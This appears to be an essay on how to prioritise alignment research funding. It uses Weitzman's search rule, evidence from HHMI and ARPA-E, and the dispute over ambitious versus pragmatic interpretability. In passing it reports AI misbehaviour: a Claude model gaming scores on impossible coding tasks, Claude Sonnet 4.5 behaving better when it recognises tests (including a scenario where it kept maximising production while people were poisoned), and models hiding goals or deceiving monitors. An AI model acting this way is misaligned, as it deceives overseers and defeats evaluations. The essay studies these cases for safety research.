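The company should develop omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, quicker, safer and worth far more by itself. If omega succeeds, the company can stop without paying for alpha, and if omega fails, alpha is still available. Starting with omega has an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

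Weitzman's general rule gives each option a reservation price, the size of a sure reward that would make someone indifferent between taking it and paying to try the option. The searcher tries the option with the highest reservation price first, and stops when the best result so far is higher than every remaining reservation price. If an option costs *c* and gives a reward *R* with probability *p*, and otherwise nothing, then ignoring interest,

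reservation price = *R* − *c* / *p*.

A wider spread at the top of an option's range raises its reservation price, while the bottom of the range has no effect because the searcher can always fall back on something else. Weitzman concludes that "low-probability high-payoff situations should be prime candidates for early investigation". *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, adds that the searcher can also learn more about what to do next from the riskier option.

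Suppose that L and M each cost the equivalent of 0.05 points of risk reduction, that only the larger payoff counts if both succeed, and that *p* is 0.4%. After costs, M is worth 0.07 points and L only 0.014. But L's reservation price is 16 − 0.05 / 0.004 = 3.5 points, while M's is about 0.12, so the funder should try L first.

The advantage of trying L first is tiny, though, because it saves the cost of M only if L succeeds. With a 0.4% chance of success and a cost of 0.05 points, the expected saving is 0.0002 points. Omega had a one in five chance of making alpha unnecessary, but few alignment long shots are nearly that likely to succeed.

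The rule also assumes that the searcher can try the other options later. Weitzman notes that the company should choose alpha if it can develop only one technology, and that a firm deadline favours less risky options. He adds that a cheap, low-risk project may be worth doing first if it provides modest benefits while the search continues. Monitoring methods might provide such benefits.

Two other changes to the problem matter for alignment. Weitzman assumes that results are independent, but suspects that an option should be tested earlier if its result reveals a lot about the others. If ten agendas rely on the same doubtful theory, one pilot that tests the theory can inform all ten decisions. He also assumes that nobody can take a reward without first paying to learn what it is. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, drops that assumption and finds that the best order of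 testing and the best time to stop can both change. A funder who already knows roughly what M offers can use it as the fallback without a pilot, and spend the whole testing budget on L.

### Testing the weakest step first

Within a single agenda, researchers often start with the parts they know how to do. *Research as a stochastic decision process* (Steinhardt, 2018) argues that this wastes time, as does starting with the quickest tasks. It recommends starting with the task that provides the most information per unit of time, which is often the one most likely to fail.

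Suppose an agenda needs two independent steps, each of which takes a month. One has a 90% chance of working and the other 10%, so the agenda has a 9% chance of success in either order. Starting with the easy step takes 1.9 months on average, because the researchers will probably go on to the hard one. Starting with the hard step takes 1.1 months on average, because they will usually find out within the first month that the agenda has failed.

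The best order depends on how long each step takes as well as how likely it is to fail. If the hard step took twelve months instead of one, starting with the easy step would be slightly better, with an expected total of 11.8 months instead of 12.1. The better first step is the one with the higher chance of failure per month, which here is the easy step, at 10% compared with 7.5% for the hard one.

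Steinhardt reports that he made little progress for over a year before adopting this approach, then finished a project every four months on average. This is weak evidence, because he is only one researcher and had made other changes too, but the arithmetic does not depend on his experience.

For ARC, this advice suggests that a pilot should fund an attempt to detect the structure that training adds to a network, rather than better estimates of how simple networks behave. ARC understands that structure much less well. Such a pilot is harder to arrange if the difficult step depends on the easier ones, or if nobody yet knows how to begin it.

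### Patient funding in medical research

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a non-profit, typically appoints researchers for five years and lets them change direction. If it does not renew an appointment, it pays for two more years while the researcher looks for other funding. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder, typically gives a three-year grant for a specific project and is less forgiving of failure at renewal.

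The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. Its comparison group was 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and needed grants from other sources, especially the NIH. Excluding people with no close counterpart in the other group left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. The study gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists, then compared how each group's output changed.

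"Incentives and Creativity" estimates that an appointment from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) increased a scientist's output of papers by 39%. It increased the number of papers among the most cited 5% in the field by 55%, and among the top 1% by 97%. HHMI scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that did worse than their own least-cited earlier work. This would be expected if they were taking bigger risks.

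The groups had similar results for the first three years, and the gains began to appear only after four or five. A funder who compared the groups after three years would have concluded that the extra freedom achieved nothing.

HHMI's own first review is lenient. HHMI ended about 16% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remaining ones at the second. Scientists who had published more were more likely to pass the second review, but not the first.

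HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, so its panels may have picked people who were about to try something new anyway. It also gave them generous budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers did. The study therefore supports giving good scientists time and freedom, but it cannot separate the effect of doing so from the effect of more money. *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of how scientific labs allocate their resources, also suggests that exploring helps. In its simulations, labs that did no exploring would have produced substantially less work and received fewer citations.

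### Active management at ARPA-E

The US government founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), now called DARPA, in 1958 to prevent technological surprises such as the Soviet satellite Sputnik. Several agencies have since copied it, including ARPA-E, which has funded energy research since 2009. Staff hired for a few years choose the projects, agree on technical milestones with the researchers and review progress every quarter. They can end a project or change its budget or schedule.

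These powers make it easier to take risks at the start. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) reports that about half of the projects ARPA-E chose between 2009 and 2015 would have missed out on funding if the agency had ranked proposals only by their reviewers' average scores.

ARPA-E seldom stops a project early. The National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations* looked at 440 completed projects and found that the agency had ended only 25 of them early, or about 6%. On average, it added $0.2 million to a project's budget and half a year to its schedule. Staff rated each project green, yellow or red every quarter, with red meaning that it had missed a major milestone and might not recover. About 61% of projects were never rated red. A project rated red had a 34% chance of a better rating the next quarter, so ending every project at its first red rating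 would have stopped some that later recovered.

Staff do seem to respond when a project is going badly. *Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) used ARPA-E's internal records and found that changes to projects depended more on poor performance than on strong performance. Projects that staff had cut were less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. This suggests that staff cut the right projects, although the cuts themselves could also have prevented results.

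Nobody has shown that the approach as a whole produces more breakthroughs. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues point out that one great success can justify many failures, but such successes are too rare to count within the time politicians allow. People dispute even simpler measures. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* reports the agency's complaint that a study of its start-ups left out companies that grew out of university research.

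### How much of this applies to alignment

ARPA-style management needs a mission with measurable goals and intermediate targets. For example, one ARPA-E programme considered only batteries and other storage projected to cost $100 per kilowatt-hour. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues consider a project to revolutionise understanding of the human brain a poor fit for this approach, because nobody can practically measure how well scientists understand the brain.

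Chain-of-thought monitoring suits this kind of management because a funder can measure how often a monitor catches deception planted by researchers. Parts of ARC's programme suit it too. A funder could first ask for estimates that use the same compute as running a network many times but are more accurate, and then ask for the same result on larger networks. The goal of fully understanding neural networks is more like the brain project.

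A pilot can only test a method on existing systems, though, so the pilot's accuracy, in the earlier table's sense, may be much lower than its results suggest.

The HHMI results transfer less directly to alignment because they come from exceptional scientists in an established field and measure citations, not safety. The delay of four or five years is also a problem, because if powerful AI arrives by 2030, an alignment funder starting in late 2026 might not see the benefits of patient funding in time.

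### Late signals, broken rules and lost time

Some agendas give no useful signal until late. Sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, are one example. In the invented example, a separate test of L that used half the budget would not be worth funding.

But early grants often pay for work that L needs anyway. Suppose the funder spends a share *s* of the budget on L before learning which factor-of-ten range *p* lies in. If *p* is above 1%, they finish L and have wasted nothing. Otherwise, they spend the rest on M. The expected risk reduction is 0.246 − 0.073 × *s* points. Even if the funder learned the range only after spending 60% of the budget, the expected reduction would be 0.203 points, still better than the 0.174 from committing to L at the start.

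If a funder initially prefers M and there is a 50% chance that L is impossible, starting L is worthwhile only if the signal arrives before they have spent about two-thirds of the budget.

These calculations assume that funders stop when they should. ARPA-E ended few projects early, perhaps because few deserved to end or because staff were reluctant to end them. Staff added or deleted a milestone in at least 45% of projects, but the agency's records don't show whether they did so because the researchers had learned something or to keep the project alive. If L's funder ignored half of all bad results, the pilot would lose half its value. A funder who preferred M, paid for a pilot of L and then never stopped would get L's 0.087 points instead of M's 0.12.

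A funder can decide before the pilot which results would end the funding, but strict rules can make researchers cautious. Manso's theory, which the HHMI study was designed to test, implies that people explore more if their funder promises not to drop them after early failure, even when dropping them would later make sense. Researchers who will lose their jobs if the pilot fails have a reason to choose one that cannot fail, and the funder learns nothing from such a pilot. HHMI's practice of funding "people, not projects" suggests a compromise for alignment: the funder can stop funding an agenda but keep paying the researchers while they find another.

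A pilot also takes time. Suppose it is free but delays L, which lowers L's chance of finishing before powerful AI arrives. In the invented example, the pilot is still worthwhile if the delay removes less than about 46% of L's chance of success. A funder can avoid most of the delay by making the pilot the first part of the real work. They could also fund M at the same time, but this would leave less money for L if the pilot goes well.

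### When AI systems do the research

AI agents could make pilots much cheaper, particularly for work with a measurable target. If an agent can propose a monitoring method, test it and read the score, it can try many versions without waiting for a person. In the invented example, a pilot that uses 35% of the budget is not worth buying, but if the same pilot uses only 3.5%, it leaves the funder with an expected 0.238 points after paying for it.

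A pilot with 60% accuracy is still worth nothing, even if it is cheap. The savings are useful only if the score measures what the funder cares about. An agent may raise the score without solving the problem, as Claude Opus 4.7 often tried to do on impossible coding tasks.

Automation may also help modest agendas more than long shots, because modest agendas usually have goals that are easier to measure. If automation raised M's chance of success from 60% to 90%, M would be worth 0.18 points, slightly more than L. But M would need less outside funding if AI developers could then do the same work cheaply themselves.

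Theory-heavy agendas might benefit from progress in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*).

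Suppose L needs four independent steps, each with an 18% chance of success. Its overall chance is about 0.1%, far below break-even. If AI systems raised the chance of one step to 90%, L's chance would be about 0.5%, still below break-even. If they did the same for two steps, it would be 2.6%, and L would be well ahead of M. A funder therefore needs to know how many of an agenda's steps are mathematical problems that someone can state precisely.

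Alignment theory may have few such steps. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it cannot show that those assumptions hold for a real network or that a formal definition of catastrophic behaviour covers everything people fear. For ARC, choosing the right problem may be harder than solving it. The manuscripts provide no direct evidence of how well AI systems do that kind of work. A funder could test this cheaply by asking an AI system to attempt one of ARC's less well-defined problems and paying experts to judge the result.

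The same progress could also shorten the time available. If L had a 2.6% chance of success with enough time, but only a 25% chance of having that time, its overall chance of success would be about 0.66%, and M would again be the better choice.

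## The dispute over fully reverse-engineering neural networks

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks, one of the best-known long shots in alignment, and had moved to more practical work. Within a week, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, published a defence of the old goal. Both sides had seen much the same experiments, so their dispute is a good test of whether differences over the probability of success, the payoff and the decision rule can explain a real disagreement.

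### What a full account would explain

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal arithmetic produces its output. A language model converts text into lists of numbers, called activations, and changes them layer by layer using other numbers, called weights, that were set during training. Researchers can read every activation and weight, but they don't know what most of them represent. The ambitious goal is to describe the network's algorithms completely enough that a person could trace why it produces any given output.

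Single neurons are a poor place to start, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers built sparse autoencoders to undo this. A sparse autoencoder approximates a list of activations **x** as a sum of fixed patterns,

**x** ≈ *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f*ₙ**d**ₙ,

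where each **d** is a pattern and each *f* is its strength. There are usually many more patterns than neurons, but only a few have a strength above zero for any one piece of text. Researchers hope that each pattern, or feature, stands for a single concept. Whatever the sum leaves out is the approximation error.

### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that progress by the team and others towards the ambitious goal of full reverse-engineering had been disappointing. Superposition can stretch across several layers. When researchers disable one part of a network to see what it does, other parts compensate and hide the effect, which is known as self-repair. Current systems also reason at length and use tools over many steps, so even a single decision involves a long chain of computations. Neel Nanda, who leads the team,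 was a founding figure of the field. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision "probably dead".

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how much it could reduce the approximation error for a given number of active features. The error fell, but nobody knew what a smaller error made possible. The team learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on these features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but this mostly turned out to be false. Attempts to remove particular knowledge from a model also went poorly. However, sparse autoencoders did help researchers discover things they were not looking for, such as internal signals that distinguish people and places a model knows facts about from those it does not. They also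 helped expose a hidden goal that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

Google DeepMind cut back its research on sparse autoencoders because the results did not justify the effort the field was putting into it, though the tool still had some use. A separate reason to doubt that sparse autoencoders can lead to full understanding is that larger ones keep revealing new concepts in what smaller ones left as error, and the error shows no sign of going away. Neither finding rules out a better tool, and the DeepMind team accepts that ambitious work might succeed with more time and investment.

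The team now works on measurable tasks in current models, choosing tasks that resemble problems it expects in future models. It allows about two weeks of open-ended exploration before looking for such a task, which is a strict form of staged funding. It wants research to pay off within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI is only two to five years away. It calls ambitious work "one bet among several" and does not ask everyone to stop it, but argues that the next researcher would probably do more good on practical problems.

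### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested, so a perfect score was no longer good evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested, then subtracted that direction while the model ran. According to Google DeepMind, misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction, which didn't require a full account of how the model works.

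Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes one such test, in which the model ran a fictional industrial site. It normally recognised the test and refused to take part. When researchers suppressed a feature labelled "fake or suspicious content", the model kept maximising production even after learning that contaminated water was poisoning people downstream.

The 8% figure is not the model's true rate of misbehaviour. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that suppressing such features increased misaligned behaviour only in some cases. The subtracted direction might also have contained something that caused misbehaviour by itself, although Google DeepMind doubts this. Anthropic found that the model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors under all of these interventions. It also examined 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model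 without intervening, and the features only weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned. Anthropic did not know how the effect worked, but suggested that noticing a test might remind the model of its ethical principles.

The audit showed that the tests were unreliable, but not how the model would behave in real use. The problem has continued with a later model, Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic reports that this model says it is being tested much more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity seems largely to distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour have so far been modest.

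### Gao's case for the big bet

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao argues that understanding a model is most valuable when its behaviour cannot show what is going on inside it, such as whether it is scheming. He compares practical methods to debugging by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which can reveal several false assumptions at once.

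Gao also expects AGI to look very different from current models. If developers don't know why a method works, they can't tell when it will stop working. He grants that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks "the point of doing research is to make big bets with big payoffs".

Gao's evidence of progress is that circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, are getting smaller. In 2022, researchers studied how a small language model picks the right name to finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, which move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500, and the researchers did not try to explain the layers between the heads. Gao reports that his team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen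 channels and neurons.

This comparison makes the new method look better than it should because the networks are different. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained new networks in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. In the sparsest, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A fairer comparison is with ordinary networks that predict Python code equally well. On 20 simple coding tasks, the sparse networks' circuits were about sixteen times smaller than those of the ordinary networks.

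One of these circuits closes quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the network produces. The network could still do the task when the researchers froze everything outside the circuit at its average activity, but its performance collapsed when they removed only the circuit.

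The researchers also used another circuit to predict a mistake. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the network averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should dilute that average and lead the network to close a nested list as if it were flat. The network did make this mistake, and long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary networks of similar ability.

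This work gives real understanding, but only of very small circuits. Gao and colleagues analyzed three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent roughly a day on each. They could not scale their sparse networks beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they doubted that such networks would ever match the best AI systems, because they are extremely inefficient to train and run. In the longer term, Gao hopes researchers would learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2 by studying a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. The team is also trying to link sparse networks to existing ordinary ones and has preliminary results.

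Gao conceded in December 2025 that randomly chosen neurons and connections were much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since narrowed that gap. Its tests suggest that researchers can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time in sparse networks, but not in the ordinary network used for comparison. But explaining weights separately does not show how thousands of them work together, and the result does not reduce the compute that sparse networks need.

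### Whether full understanding is possible

One reader of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* replied that humans probably cannot fully understand AI systems, because these systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold in mind. Studying one question at a time does not help much, since being certain of an answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. Researchers could settle for strong but inconclusive evidence, but self-repair makes even that hard to get, and the reader saw little reason to call this weaker goal ambitious.

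Yet the same reader wanted most of these agendas in the overall portfolio because they seemed especially likely to give researchers new abilities and to remain useful for very different AI systems. The reader thought it quite plausible that they and Gao hardly disagreed about what people should do.

This combination makes sense if success is not all or nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that complete understanding has a 0.1% chance and would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 16 percentage points, like long shot L. That chance alone is worth 0.016 points in expectation, far less than modest agenda M's 0.12. Suppose there is also a 1.9% chance that the research falls short of complete understanding but can reliably detect hidden aims, which would reduce the risk by 6 points. This partial success adds 0.114 points, bringing the total to 0.13, slightly more than M offers.

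Another reader of the post defended the claim that full reverse-engineering would have a large benefit. If developers use an interpretability tool as a warning signal and keep adjusting models until the signal disappears, they may produce models that hide the problem. This limits how useful practical tools can be. A full account of the network should be harder to fool, and would let developers correct the cause. The comment *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* makes a similar argument. It suggests that ambitious work could conceivably guarantee that an AI reports its beliefs honestly, while pragmatic work probably only strengthens existing strategies.

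Such guarantees would require nearly complete understanding, so the largest payoffs are also the least likely. An advocate cannot fairly combine the payoff of a guarantee with the probability of finding a useful but incomplete explanation.

### The charge of marginalism

In a comment on Google DeepMind's announcement, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo wrote that the company's way of choosing research may steer people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Ngo complained that a generation of safety researchers had acquired a "marginalist" mindset, and that large parts of the field no longer even tried to solve misalignment.

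He later regretted the word and clarified that his main targets were evaluations, forecasting and other work that mostly helps to persuade politicians. He contrasted this with engineering, which makes models better aligned, and with science, which might explain something fundamental about intelligence. He wanted more science, and feared that interpretability would turn into engineering and then move towards persuasion.

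Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) also appeals to the history of science. Venetian glassmakers were selling spectacles when Galileo ground their glass into telescope lenses. He pointed his telescope at the sky, where there was no practical reason to look, and saw the moons of Jupiter. After a reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, Bau added that Galileo already cared about whether the Earth orbits the Sun.

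These examples show that curiosity can lead to great discoveries, but not how often it does. People remember Galileo, Newton and Darwin because they succeeded, and a funder would also need to know about the curious people who found nothing. Bau also has a different aim from most others in this dispute. He thinks people should investigate what thinking is even if the answer has no practical use. Someone who shares that aim can fund ambitious interpretability without claiming it reduces risk.

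Rohin Shah, the lead author of the Google DeepMind paper that favours "anytime" measures, answered Ngo in the comments on Google DeepMind's announcement. He said that many people think incremental work can reduce risk substantially, and that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from such work. In his view, chain-of-thought monitoring and several other current methods could each make the difference between a catastrophe and no catastrophe. Another participant agreed that nothing was likely to "solve" alignment, but still expected incremental work to reduce risk greatly. A complete change of approach might achieve more, or waste a lot of time.

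Shah's argument assumes that extra effort helps most when the outcome is in doubt, as in the earlier example of lobbying for a bill. If humanity's future is in doubt in this way, many ordinary improvements should help. Shah acknowledged an exception, in which there is, say, a 70% chance that everything is almost certain to go well and a 30% chance that it is almost certain to go badly.

That possibility changes the invented example a lot. If L succeeds, it raises the chance of survival from 80% to 96%, which multiplies the odds by six, from 4:1 to 24:1. If M succeeds, it raises the odds by about 1.3%. Now suppose the initial 80% chance of survival is an average of two cases. There is an 80% chance that alignment is easy, in which case survival is 99% likely, and a 20% chance that it is hard, in which case survival is only 4% likely.

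| Effect of success (invented) | One 80% chance of survival | Alignment is either easy or very hard |
|---|---|---|
| L multiplies the odds of survival by six | 16 points | 3.9 points |
| M raises the odds of survival by 1.3% | 0.2 points | 0.02 points |
| L's break-even probability | 0.75% | 0.3% |

Both agendas are worth less in the second column, but M loses more. Someone who thinks the danger is concentrated in the case where alignment is hard therefore has reason to favour long shots, even if they are no more worried overall than someone who prefers incremental work. The advantage disappears if L is much less likely to succeed in that case, because most of L's value now comes from it.

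Ngo and Shah also disagreed about the risk of safety research doing harm. Ngo thought mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, the theoretical study of intelligent agents, were almost the only parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good. He could not tell whether much of the rest helped or hurt. Shah thought that any group in the field, including the scientific ones, had at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but he still expected incremental work as a whole to reduce risk a good deal. He added that if Ngo thought people should avoid anything with a chance of backfiring, they disagreed about decision theory.

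### A possible trap for practical research

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post by yogesh, criticises the compromise of studying a model's internals but judging the work by practical results. It argues that researchers who do this take on the extra work of looking inside the model, then have to compete with methods that skip that step. Projects survive if they beat those methods, whether or not anyone learns how the model works.

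As an example, yogesh cites natural language autoencoders, a tool Anthropic announced in May 2026 that turns a model's activations into readable text. Its developers warned that the text could describe things the activations do not contain. People who use the tool therefore cannot be sure they have understood the model, and might raise the alarm over reasoning that never took place. The post concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding models or to improving a practical measure.

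That choice is too stark, since the bracket experiment was a practical test that the researchers passed only because they knew how the circuit worked. Google DeepMind describes another such test, in which some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to find it. The criticism is stronger for research that takes years to become useful, since a two-week limit might end it before anyone could design a fair test. Practical measures can also mislead. The team itself warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a test by catching only open admissions, and then miss strategic deception.

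### Where the disagreement comes from

Most of the arguments concern the facts that go into an expected-value calculation:

| Source of disagreement | For practical work | For the ambitious goal |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability | Approximation error persists, and sparse networks are too expensive | Circuits have become much smaller, and AI may soon do much of the research |
| Payoff | Partial understanding was enough to expose unreliable tests | Full understanding should carry over to new systems and be harder to fool |
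| Partial benefits | People get useful tools sooner by aiming for them directly | Explaining small networks gives researchers knowledge and methods that they can use elsewhere |
| Decision rule | Accept some risk of harm if the work helps on average | Perhaps avoid work that could backfire |

If everyone agreed on the numbers, only the disagreement in the last row would remain, and that row comes from a single exchange between Ngo and Shah. Gao's appeal to big bets and the DeepMind team's claim about where the next researcher would do most good are both ordinary expected-value arguments. Neither side gives numbers, but two people who both maximise expected value will choose differently if their estimates of the success probability fall on opposite sides of the break-even point.

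The division between worst-case rules and expected value does not match the two camps either. Ngo argues for ambitious science over incremental engineering because it is unlikely to backfire, a reason that usually sounds cautious.

Even the estimates may differ less than the rhetoric suggests. The DeepMind team thinks some of the field should keep doing curiosity-driven science, though its members disagree about how much. They also find it hard to tell whether too many people are working on full reverse-engineering. The number matters because returns diminish as more people work on it, so finding out what interpretability researchers currently do could settle part of the dispute.

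### What ambitious work leaves behind

A pure long shot is worth nothing if it fails. Ambitious interpretability has already produced tools and knowledge without reaching its goal, so its value is better written as

expected risk reduction = *p* × *v* + *b*,

where *b* is the average reduction in risk from by-products that arrive whether or not the agenda succeeds. In the invented example, L's break-even probability becomes (0.12 − *b*) / 16.

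| Expected value of L's by-products (invented) | L's break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75% |
| 0.05 points | 0.44% |
| 0.10 points | 0.125% |
| 0.12 points or more | 0 |

By-products also make the uncertainty about *p* less important. When *p* could be anything from 0.001% to 10%, L's value without by-products varies by a factor of 10,000. With by-products worth 0.05 points, L's value ranges from about 0.05 to 1.65 points, a factor of 33. A funder who thinks there is a 50% chance that L's goal is impossible would choose M if L had no by-products, but would choose L with them because they raise its value from 0.087 to 0.137 points. If the by-products were worth more than 0.12 points, even a maximin funder would choose L.

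Research on sparse autoencoders produced the clearest by-products for safety, which are methods for finding unexpected features and hidden goals. Another by-product is trained researchers. Google DeepMind says that the skills and habits of mechanistic interpretability researchers transfer well to practical safety problems, so the years its team spent on the ambitious goal, which it has since abandoned, also prepared it for that work.

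*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives a longer list of benefits from interpretability in general. In 2013, researchers built a record-breaking image classifier using a new way of seeing which parts of an image a network relied on. Later work on circuits that copy repeated patterns led to better language-model designs, and other discoveries improved steering and image recognition. Better steering may help safety directly, but most of these advances make AI more capable. If they lead to dangerous systems sooner, *b* could be negative. By-products that added 0.05 points of risk would raise L's break-even probability to about 1.06%.

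A funder should also exclude any benefits that practical researchers would have produced anyway. The subtraction used in the Sonnet 4.5 audit needed only a pair of prompts, not years of work on sparse autoencoders. If four-fifths of a 0.05-point benefit would have occurred without L, only 0.01 points belong in *b*, and L's break-even probability is 0.69%, almost the same as with no by-products.
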